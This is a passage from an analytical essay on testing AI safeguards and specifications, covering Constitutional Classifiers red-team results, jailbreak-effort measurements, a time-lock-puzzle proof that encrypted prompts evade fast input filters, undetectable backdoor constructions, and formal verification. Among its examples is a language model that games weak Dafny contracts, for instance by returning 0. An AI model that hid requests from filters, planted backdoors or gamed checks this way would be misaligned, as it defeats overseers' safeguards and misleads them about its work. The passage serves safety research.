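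In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report further attacks on the earlier design and a series of replacements. The earlier output classifier read answers without the questions that prompted them, and attackers exploited this. The new classifiers read both together. In the final version, a probe on the model's activations screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a separate classifier, and the system bases its decision on a weighted average of their scores.

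The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk flaw if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions.

| System | Red-team attempts | High-risk flaws | Flaws per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
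| Final version with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final version and found no universal jailbreak. This time they attacked the practical system itself, which has a refusal rate low enough for everyday use. It also uses about a fortieth of the computation of the second system in the table.

The number of flaws found is not very strong evidence that the final version is harder to break, although the table makes it look stronger. Red-teamers found four universal jailbreaks in the earlier design, or one for every 174,000 attempts. If the final version were just as easy to break, 198,000 attempts would find 1.1 on average, and none about 32% of the time. The same calculation gives about a 12% chance of finding at most one high-risk flaw. These figures assume that attempts were equally productive in every programme, which is doubtful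 because the bounties, questions and guarded models changed.

Participants in the bounty programme for the two-classifier system found no method that made the system answer all the questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would. Experts outside the programme later found universal jailbreaks that the participants had missed, although this took a lot of effort and automated tools.

### Measuring effort

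If skilled attackers usually succeed eventually, the time they need is more informative than whether they succeed. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the red team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had broken every model it tried. One model took about ten minutes, while another, released six months later, took over seven hours. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the difference in expert effort between two such models at 40-fold.

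Davies attributes the improvement mainly to companies' investment in defences, since more capable models were only slightly harder to break. Companies also invested selectively. On one model, attacks aimed at biological misuse took about five hours, compared with about ten minutes for attacks aimed at other kinds of harm. A company that reports only the figure for biological misuse could mislead readers about how well the model resists other attacks.

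Such figures go out of date quickly because attackers improve too. In February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacker model that OpenAI trained against other models that were learning to defend themselves. The attacker model found a type of attack that OpenAI's researchers say they had not seen before. A failed search by people in 2025 is therefore limited evidence about what an attacker with such a tool could find.

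New evidence of jailbreaks can emerge within days of a model's release. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports that more than 1,000 hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak. Three days after the release, the US government restricted access to the model because of a cybersecurity jailbreak, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. That jailbreak may not have been universal, so it doesn't contradict the test result, but it shows that "no universal jailbreak" is a much weaker claim than "no serious jailbreak".

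### Graders that also need testing

In both Constitutional Classifiers papers, a language model judged whether an attack had succeeded by scoring each answer against a rubric that other language models had drawn up from unguarded answers. Anthropic was thus testing one learned specification with another. If a third model tested the grader, that model would need testing too. Durán and Formanek faced the same problem with their sources of reliability and could not say where the chain of checks ends.

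The regress does little harm if each grader has an easier job than the system it tests and the chain soon reaches people who can check the answers themselves. The grader's job here is easier in some ways, because it is given the question the attacker was trying to answer and a reference answer, and it can run more slowly. A chemist can also read a sample of its verdicts.

After the public demonstration, Anthropic reviewed the grader's records and found that the grader had refused to grade about 1% of submissions. An improved grader, also a language model, would have changed the result of 0.26% of all submissions. The affected share of successful submissions could be larger if most attacks failed.

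Even a low rate of grading errors matters when an attack has to succeed on every question. If a grader overlooked 5% of harmful answers at random, it would credit a true universal jailbreak with all ten questions only 60% of the time. A second attempt, or a person who looked closely at attempts that fell just short, would catch many of the jailbreaks the grader failed to credit.

Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful reports in the contest to break the prototype had mostly exploited the grader, not the classifiers. Long answers full of loosely related technical detail could score points without being much use to anyone building a weapon. This excess credit made the defence look weaker than it was, so it doesn't threaten the conclusion that nobody fully succeeded. But attackers who were scoring points this way were not looking for a real way past the classifiers, so the 4,720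 hours probably overstate how much effort went into finding one.

The regress is most harmful when the grader and the classifier make the same errors. Both came from the Claude family in these tests. If neither recognised a certain kind of dangerous answer, the test would record a successful attack as a failure. More grading by similar models would not reveal the mistake, but a human expert or a grader from another developer might.

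### Prompts that no fast filter can detect

Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026) reports a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt gets past them, however well people search for weaknesses. The proof does not show how to find that prompt or how long it would take.

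Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove a more specific result about filters that check prompts before a model receives them. They assume that the filter cannot look inside the model, must let ordinary prompts through, and runs much faster than the model. They also assume that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle is a message that someone can seal quickly but that others can open only after a long series of computing steps that more computers would not shorten.

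A standard puzzle uses repeated squaring. A small example starts with 2 and squares it five times, keeping only the remainder on division by 33 after each step. The results are 4, 16, 25, 31 and 4. Five squarings give 2^32, and someone who knows that 33 is 3 × 11 can take a shortcut by working out that 2^32 leaves the same remainder as 2^12. When the divisor is a product of two enormous primes and there are billions of squarings, the person who chose the primes can get the answer almost immediately, but as far as anyone knows, everyone else has to do all the squarings.

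In the proof, the attacker encrypts a harmful request with the answer to such a puzzle. The encrypted text looks random. Ordinary prompts involve many arbitrary choices between words, so the attacker lets the encrypted text determine those choices, which produces a prompt that looks innocent. The model has time to recover the puzzle, solve it and follow the hidden request, but the filter has too little time to solve it and cannot tell this prompt from an ordinary one without the solution.

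The theorem shows that such a model could exist. Ball and colleagues admit that the one they construct is contrived, but they note that flaws in cryptography and software have often seemed artificial until someone exploited them. The theorem rules out any guarantee that a fast external filter will work for every possible model. This is a narrower result than their conclusion that external filters cannot make AI safe. How well a filter works for a particular model still has to be tested.

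A separate proof concerns filters that read the model's answers. It covers filters with more computing power than the model, but it applies only when harm itself is hard to recognise, as in a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients. It does not apply where a specialist would easily recognise an answer as instructions for a weapon.

One response is to give the prompt filter as much computing power as the model. Ball and colleagues object that anyone with such a filter could use it in place of the untrusted model, and that the filter would need aligning too. This objection seems hasty, since a company might trust a large network to accept or reject prompts without trusting it to carry out long tasks. But such a filter would be expensive and would still need red-teaming.

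Another response is to look inside the model. Anthropic's probe takes very little compute to run, but it uses the results of the model's computation, so the theorem does not cover it. If the model decoded a hidden request, its activations would have to reflect that somehow, but nobody has proved that a probe would recognise it.

### Backdoors that testing cannot reveal

Even full access to a network may not reveal a backdoor if the person who trained it was dishonest. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm hides a backdoor in the classifier, which lets it use a secret key to change a few digits of any application so that the classifier approves it. The bank's held-out tests show normal accuracy because ordinary applications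 almost never trigger the backdoor by chance.

Their first construction uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The network checks each input for a valid signature and changes its decision if there is one. Unless testers can forge signatures, they cannot feasibly find even one input on which this network differs from one without the backdoor. Red-teamers who can only send queries would therefore find no backdoor whether or not one existed, so their failure would not be evidence that the network is free of one.

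Someone who could read the weights might notice the part that checks signatures, but the second construction has no such part. The firm runs the standard training algorithm on the bank's own data and tampers only with the random numbers the algorithm uses. No efficient test can distinguish the result from an honestly trained network, even given the weights, the data and those random numbers. The proof assumes that certain problems in cryptography and statistics are hard, and it covers only two simple kinds of network. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether it extends to other popular training methods.

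These results matter most to a company that uses a reward model or classifier from an untrusted supplier, and less when only the raters are dishonest. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can influence training only through the labels. If those labels are enough to teach a network the hidden rule, a defender with as many labelled examples can repeat the training and learn the rule too. The same argument applies to false comparisons that pass through a reward model into a policy. But the defender needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, and an attacker can make those hard to obtain.

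It may be possible to disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest adding random noise to each input, which can mask the small changes that trigger the backdoor. The defender must know roughly how large those changes are, and an attacker who knows about the noise can plan for it. When the supplier only provides computing power, the client could instead supply the random numbers used in training and require proof that training followed the agreed procedure.

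### Layers and repairs

Companies rely on several imperfect defences. If two filters each miss 10% of attacks and their errors are unrelated, only 1% of attacks get past both. If half the attacks that get past the first filter also get past the second, 5% get through. Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of prompts from the prototype contest and found that attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against a model with only its own safety training. An input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding an output classifier reduced it to 0.5%.

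Those rates describe a fixed set of attacks. A new attacker can search for a prompt that beats every layer at once, so layers help most when they fail in different ways. In the 2026 paper, scores on jailbreak attempts were less correlated between the probe and a separate classifier than between two separate classifiers. This may explain why combining the probe with a classifier worked better than combining two classifiers.

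Companies can also repair a classifier after attackers get past it. Vassilev recommends constant red-teaming, frequent updates and plans for limiting damage, to make new attacks cost more than attackers can afford. Fable 5 returned to general use on July 1, 2026, after Anthropic dealt with the jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) say in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to report one.

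Repairing flaws as they appear is reasonable when a single failure does limited damage, but much less so for weapons that could kill thousands of people. After a failure, a company can stop helping an attacker, but it cannot take back instructions the attacker already has.

Red-teaming results for a classifier may not hold after retraining, which produces a new network. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company rewrote part of a constitution and retrained the classifier to block fewer harmless questions, then checked that the new version still generally blocked harmful ones. Red-teamers who had failed to break the old version had not tested the new one, so retraining could have opened a gap they had no chance to find.

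## Whether formal specifications avoid the problem

Unlike engineers who retrain a classifier, engineers who change one clause of a formula know exactly what they have changed. But they can still write the wrong formula, or base it on assumptions about the world that omit something important. On October 5, 1960, radar at the American early-warning station in Thule, Greenland, picked up the rising moon, and the station reported that a large number of Soviet missiles were heading for the United States. The officials who assessed the report didn't believe it, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York.

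Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, argues that proving the warning program correct would not have prevented the false alarm. The designers had not expected the moon to reflect radar signals, so a formal specification based on their assumptions would have omitted this case. The program could have satisfied that specification and still reported an attack.

### Proofs and intentions

Smith also gives a much smaller example. A programmer wants to split a number C into two factors and writes the specification

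A × B = C

Suppose a specification requires a program to return two integers whose product is the input. The programmer proves that a program satisfies it, enters 14, and gets 1 and 14 instead of 2 and 7. The proof is correct, because 1 × 14 is 14. If the programmer adds that neither factor may be 1, the program can return −1 and −14. If the programmer then rules out negative numbers, no program can satisfy the specification for 13, whose only positive factors are 1 and 13.

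Physical objects are harder to specify. Smith imagines a contract for a refrigerator that keeps its contents between 3 and 6 degrees, uses at most 200 watts and holds half a cubic metre. The contract doesn't rule out a cold plastic bag, or a refrigerator that flings things across the room when someone opens the door. It is also too strict, since a good refrigerator would violate the contract if someone unplugged it or ran a toaster inside. People interpret such contracts using common sense, which a verifier doesn't have.

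Smith argues that a proof shows only that a program and a specification are compatible, so he would call the result "relative consistency" instead of correctness. Logicians have a precise theory of how a formula relates to a mathematical model, but no comparable theory covers how the model relates to the world. Testing a program in a simulator doesn't establish that relationship, because the simulator runs on a model too. Smith observes that people usually accept a program because it has worked reliably for a long time in its intended setting, and he regards a proof as extra insurance. His reasoning about ordinary software is close to the reliabilist argument for learned specifications.

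Fetzer (1988) goes further in *Program verification*, arguing that people can prove things about algorithms, which are logical structures, but not about programs, which are causal models of those structures. He concludes that verification cannot be a generally applicable and completely reliable way to guarantee how a program will perform. *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter to the journal that published his paper, objected that verification does not aim at an absolute guarantee.

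*Fetzer* (Ladkin, 2019), a post to a mailing list on system safety, offers a short refutation. Verifying a program means comparing it with a specification, and if the specification is logically equivalent to "true", the proof takes one step. This shows that verification is possible, but a specification that every program satisfies guarantees nothing about what the machine will do. The trivial example also doesn't refute Fetzer's narrower claim about general and complete reliability.

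### Bugs in verified systems

The practical question is how often verified programs fail, and where. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research systems in which several computers keep copies of the same data and have to stay consistent. Each system came with a machine-checked proof. The researchers found 16 bugs:

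| Where the bug was | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified program to the network and disk | 11 |
| Verification tools | 3 |
| Specifications | 2 |
| Verified protocols | 0 |

Many of the bugs in the connecting code came from false assumptions about the network. One server crashed when a client's request arrived in pieces, because its code relied on receiving the whole request at once. Another system relied on no message arriving twice, so a duplicate could overwrite new data with old. Two of the bugs in the tools could allow incorrect programs to pass verification. One of the specifications did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once.

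Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on the study and looked specifically for bugs in the protocols, which are hard to get right and have many bugs in mature systems without proofs. The proofs therefore seem to have worked very well where they applied, although three systems and 16 bugs are a small sample. The 16 bugs were mostly in components of a few hundred lines, so the researchers could build a tool to test those components, and it detects 13 of the bugs.

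The engineer Nancy Leveson, in a column that egdaylight quotes on a blog about the history of computing, attributes virtually all accidents involving software to unsafe requirements, which a proof would not correct. Only two of the 16 bugs were in specifications, but it is easier to specify how computers should copy data than how a machine should behave among people.

### Models that exploit a contract

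Optimisation can make a weak formal specification much worse, as it does with a reward model. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a language model to write programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Each task came with a formal contract, and the model earned the full reward when the verifier proved that its code met the contract. On held-out tasks, the verified reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%.

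When Tan looked at what the model had written, some of the programs did not solve their tasks. One task was about packing cowbells, but its contract required only that the result be at least zero. The model wrote a program that always returned 0. Another task asked for the area left on a farm, and the contract mentioned a ready-made function that calculated it:

a × b − a − b + 1

The model simply called that function.

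Only the first program gives wrong answers. The second gives the right area for every farm, so its contract is adequate as a specification of the program. But using that contract as a training target rewarded the model for copying a name from the question. The verifier made no mistake in either case. A company could remove every error from its grader and still get this behaviour, because the fault is in what the contract requires.

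Tan examined only five logged tasks, too few to tell how much of the 58.1% came from such shortcuts. To clean up the data, Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 score tasks from a wider collection on how faithfully the contract matched the English description, how much of the answer it revealed and how hard the task was. Filtering on these scores left 1,149 of 2,334 tasks. A new run on these tasks peaked at 24.7% and fell back to 9.7%. A larger model reached 31.1% with up to four attempts and access to the verifier's error messages between them. The filter also removed easy tasks, which would be expected to lower scores.

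The filter used a learned model to judge whether formal specifications were adequate, whereas people usually hope to use formal methods to check learned models. The learned model's judgment would also need testing.

Researchers can also test the adequacy of a formal specification more directly. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to write specifications for existing programs. Passing verification is a poor training signal for this task because a specification that requires nothing also passes. The researchers therefore ran each program, altered its outputs, and counted how many altered outputs the specification rejected.

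One of their programs returns the largest number in a list, or −1 if the list is empty. For the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 it returns 5. The researchers replaced this result with 14, 100 or 3, and replaced the result for an empty list with 99. One specification required the result for a non-empty list to be at least as large as every number in the list. It rejected only the 3, one of the four wrong results, so it scored 25%. Also requiring the result to be in the list raised the score to 75%. Both specifications were true of the program, so checking them with the verifier could not show which was better.

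This is much like testing a reward model on held-out comparisons, and it has similar limits. A language model proposes the inputs and altered outputs, so the test may miss weaknesses that those proposals don't expose. The score also measures agreement with the program, not with anyone's intentions, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. If the program has a bug, a specification that describes the buggy behavior exactly will get a perfect score.

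### What semantics adds

Formal specifications thus need empirical support too, but their semantics still has considerable value, partly because it lets people locate an error and argue about it. When the factoring program returns 1 and 14, everyone can check that the product is right, so the fault must be a missing clause. Once the programmer adds the clause and proves the new program correct, the program will never return 1 as a factor of any number. Smith adds that programmers often discover missing clauses while attempting a proof, because they have to state their assumptions.

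Parts with formal specifications also combine predictably. Huang and colleagues explain that Dafny's verifier checks a call to a function using only the function's specification, not its code. If the specification of the largest-number program leaves out that the result is in the list, nobody can prove anything that depends on this fact, even though it is always true. This rule is strict, but programmers can combine any number of proved parts without weakening the conclusion.

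Accuracy figures do not combine in this way. If a system needs 100 learned components to be right, and each is right 99% of the time with independent errors, all of them will be right only 37% of the time. That calculation also assumes that each component receives the kind of input on which its developers measured its accuracy, which may not hold because the earlier components determine what the later ones receive.

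A proof covers every input, so a solver can sometimes rule out a failure on all possible images, while a test set can contain only a tiny fraction of them.

### A trained network inside a formula

Xie and colleagues try to keep these benefits for properties that nobody can write down. In their stop-sign rule, the steering network f must slow the car whenever g, a trained network they call a specification network, detects a sign.

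To check the rule, they translate both networks into formulas, neuron by neuron, and give a solver the following conditions:

- the formula for f holds
- the formula for g holds
- g's output is "yes"
- f's output is not "decelerate"

The solver searches for an image that meets all four conditions. The rule holds if and only if no such image exists. Any image the solver finds is a counterexample that engineers can look at.

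Suppose an image is just one number x between 0 and 1, which measures how red it is. If g detects a sign when x is above 0.5, and f brakes when x is above 0.6, the solver has to find an x with

x > 0.5 and x ≤ 0.6

An x of 0.55 is a counterexample, so the rule fails. If the engineers retrain f to brake when x is above 0.4, the solver must find an x that is above 0.5 and at most 0.4. No such number exists, which proves that the rule holds for every image.

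Real networks are harder to verify because each hidden neuron can be on or off. With 60 hidden neurons there are 2^60 combinations, about a billion billion, although solvers can rule out most of them without trying each one. Xie and colleagues adapted the Marabou solver and tested three properties on networks that classify handwritten digits and German traffic signs.

| Property | Tasks | Digits | Traffic signs |
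|---|---|---|---|
| If g detects a class, f reports that class | 100 | counterexamples, one task out of time | proved for all networks |
| If an image resembles the training data, f is confident about it | 2,000 | counterexamples | counterexamples |
| f and g compute nearly the same function | 100 | counterexamples | counterexamples |

Only 50 of the 2,200 tasks ended in a proof. Those 50 used tiny networks, with 36 hidden neurons in f and 15 in g, and images of 16 by 16 pixels. Xie and colleagues think the low resolution explains why the property held. They had not trained any of the networks to satisfy the properties, so the many counterexamples are not surprising. The solver nearly always reached an answer, which shows that the method works, but the experiment gives little idea of whether it could handle a modern language model.

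A proof of the stop-sign rule, that f brakes whenever g detects a sign, guarantees that f can fail to brake at a sign only when g misses it. If g misses 1% of the signs in some population, f fails to brake at no more than 1% of them. The proof therefore limits f's miss rate to g's, but people still have to estimate g's miss rate with held-out tests. "Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" (2018) likewise warns that a proof against a learned specification is only as useful as the specification is accurate, and that models trained to be easy to verify might exploit loopholes in the specification.

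In the one-number example, a faded sign might have an x of 0.3. The network g doesn't detect it, so the rule requires nothing, and the proof remains valid even though f drives on. If g never detected any sign, every steering network would satisfy the rule, just as every program satisfies the specification "true".

This is why Xie and colleagues want engineers to train f and g on different data. If both learned from the same photographs, and none showed a faded sign, both would probably miss faded signs and the solver would find no disagreement. If g had seen faded signs, the solver could find images on which g detects a sign and f fails to brake. Using different data doesn't guarantee that the solver will find such errors, since both sets of photographs may lack faded signs.

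Someone who trusts g could also run it in the car and brake whenever it detects a sign. That gives the same guarantee without a proof, and it works for networks of any size. A proof is more attractive when g is too slow to run while driving, or when a regulator wants to check a car before it goes on sale. Xie and colleagues suggest that regulators or certification bodies might publish specification networks for this purpose. Manufacturers' systems would then have to satisfy the published network even where it is wrong.

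Covering every input also creates a problem. The solver searches all possible images, including meaningless patterns that g misclassifies as stop signs, and f has to brake for those as well. The search therefore finds g's mistakes much as optimisation finds a reward model's. For the property about confidence, Xie and colleagues found that the counterexamples were often random noise. They then considered only images that an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, reproduced well, because autoencoders usually reproduce unfamiliar images badly. The resulting counterexamples looked like digits. But the autoencoder is also a learned specification of what counts as a normal image, so it needs testing too.

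### Specifications taken from the network itself

Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, look for a specification inside the network under test. Researchers usually try to verify that a classifier gives the right answer for every image very close to a labelled one. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, a test image can be further from the nearest training image than a doctored image that fools the network. Regions around the training images large enough to include the test images would also include doctored ones, and the regions researchers could verify included none of the test images.

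Geng and colleagues use the network's neurons instead. Each neuron is either active or inactive for a given image, and images of the same digit tend to activate many of the same neurons. The researchers choose a threshold δ. A neuron belongs to the pattern for 7 as "on" if at least a share δ of the training sevens activate it, and as "off" if at most 1 − δ of them do. Lowering δ adds neurons to the pattern, so fewer images match it. Adding up their figures for all ten digits gives these totals for the 10,000 test images:

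| δ | Images that match their own digit's pattern | Matches with another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 9,749 | 208 |
| 0.99 | 7,815 | 24 |
| 0.95 | 2,924 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 778 | 0 |

A solver can then try to prove that the network classifies every possible image with the pattern for 7 as a 7. The patterns for which such proofs succeeded covered as many as 84% of the test images, up from none.

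The pattern and the answer both come from the same network, so the proof mainly shows that the network is self-consistent. Human judgment enters only through the labels that determine which images count as sevens. One test image matches the verified pattern for 1, so the network is guaranteed to classify it as a 1, but its label is 7. Geng and colleagues attribute this to imperfect data. They may be right, since some handwritten sevens look like ones, but the proof doesn't show whether the label or the network is wrong.

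### Guaranteed Safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose making proof the basis of AI safety in general. Developers would equip an AI system with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, and the specification describes which effects are acceptable. The verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it won't. The researchers argue that tests alone cannot provide this assurance because red-teamers can miss serious failures. They compare AI with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but fewer than 0.4% per decade failed once engineers had a better theory.

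"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks safety specifications from level 0, no specification, to level 7, which encodes everything people might want in every context. Level 2 consists of rules in ordinary language that a black-box AI system interprets, which fairly describes a rubric or constitution applied by a language model. Level 4 is a logical formula in which trained networks define some of the terms, as in the stop-sign rule. At level 5, AI systems write the parts of the specification and people audit all of them.

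Dalrymple and colleagues allow for learned specifications but think reward learning needs much more work before it can supply them reliably, because the data underdetermine the reward function, the result is sensitive to assumptions about how people behave, and the learned function is hard to interpret. They also require that a system be able to satisfy its safety specification completely, so that further optimisation gains nothing. A reward model usually has no such upper limit. This requirement removes one source of reward hacking, but it does not make a specification adequate. The cowbell program's contract was inadequate even though the program satisfied it completely.

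One objection, which Smith's argument anticipates, is that nobody can model the world accurately enough. Leveson likewise holds that complete discrete mathematical models of complex physical systems do not exist. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most one in a million at each step, a proof that covers 1,000 steps holds in the real world with a probability of at least 99.9%. If the chance is one in a thousand, the guaranteed probability falls to 37%. But the proof cannot establish the chance of error. People have to estimate it from how well the model has predicted events so far, and assume that it will predict future events equally well. A learned specification also depends on assuming that results from tested cases will extend to untested ones.

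They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated and dangerous plans, it must be possible to predict the world well enough to guarantee safety. This seems too quick, because an attacker needs only one plan that works, whereas a guarantee has to cover everything the system might do. An accurate model might also be impossible to read, and they accept that a model of human behaviour may have to sacrifice either accuracy or readability. They propose specifying a range of things a person might do and proving that the system is safe for all of them. This could work well for a car, since a pedestrian can move only so fast. It would probably work badly for a chatbot, because people can act on advice in so many ways that almost no advice could be proved safe.

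The most convincing reply from advocates of formal specifications is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. If the designers of the missile warning system had written down their assumption that only missiles return a strong radar signal, a reviewer might have realized that the moon does too.

They also acknowledge that attackers have broken into some formally verified systems by exploiting the hardware's physical properties, the kind of failure one would expect from Fetzer's argument. They propose specifying and proving the hardware's behaviour too, including its response to tampering. In the near term, they recommend narrow tasks, such as building a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens.

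A rule against harmful advice is much harder to formalize, because whether advice is harmful depends on so many facts about the world that a formal definition would need a very detailed world model. Developers could instead require that a system never give advice it believes to be harmful, but they would then need a reliable way to find out what the system believes. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI systems to help people write better specifications, for example by finding cases on which two candidate specifications differ. This would also help developers of reward models, who often don't know which comparisons would distinguish one candidate function from another.

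### How the two kinds of specification differ

A written specification is usually shorter and simpler than the program it governs, as Fonseca and colleagues note, so people can check it by reading. A reward model may have as many weights as the policy it trains. Its developers have to find out by experiment what it rewards before they can ask whether that is what they wanted. Someone who writes a formula such as A × B = C can skip the experiments, because reading the formula is enough to know which answers it allows.

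Writing a formula can be very slow. Tan mentions that expert mathematicians needed a month just to state one important theorem in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. But once a formula is written, a reviewer can examine it before anyone trains a model on it. A reviewer who reads the contract for the cowbell task, for example, can see that it allows a constant answer. With a reward model, the reviewer would have to guess that constant answers might score well, and then try some.

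The difference between formal and learned specifications shrinks when a formula contains terms that only people or trained networks can apply. The stop-sign rule specifies exactly what f must do when g detects a stop sign, but its definition of a stop sign is no more precise than g's.
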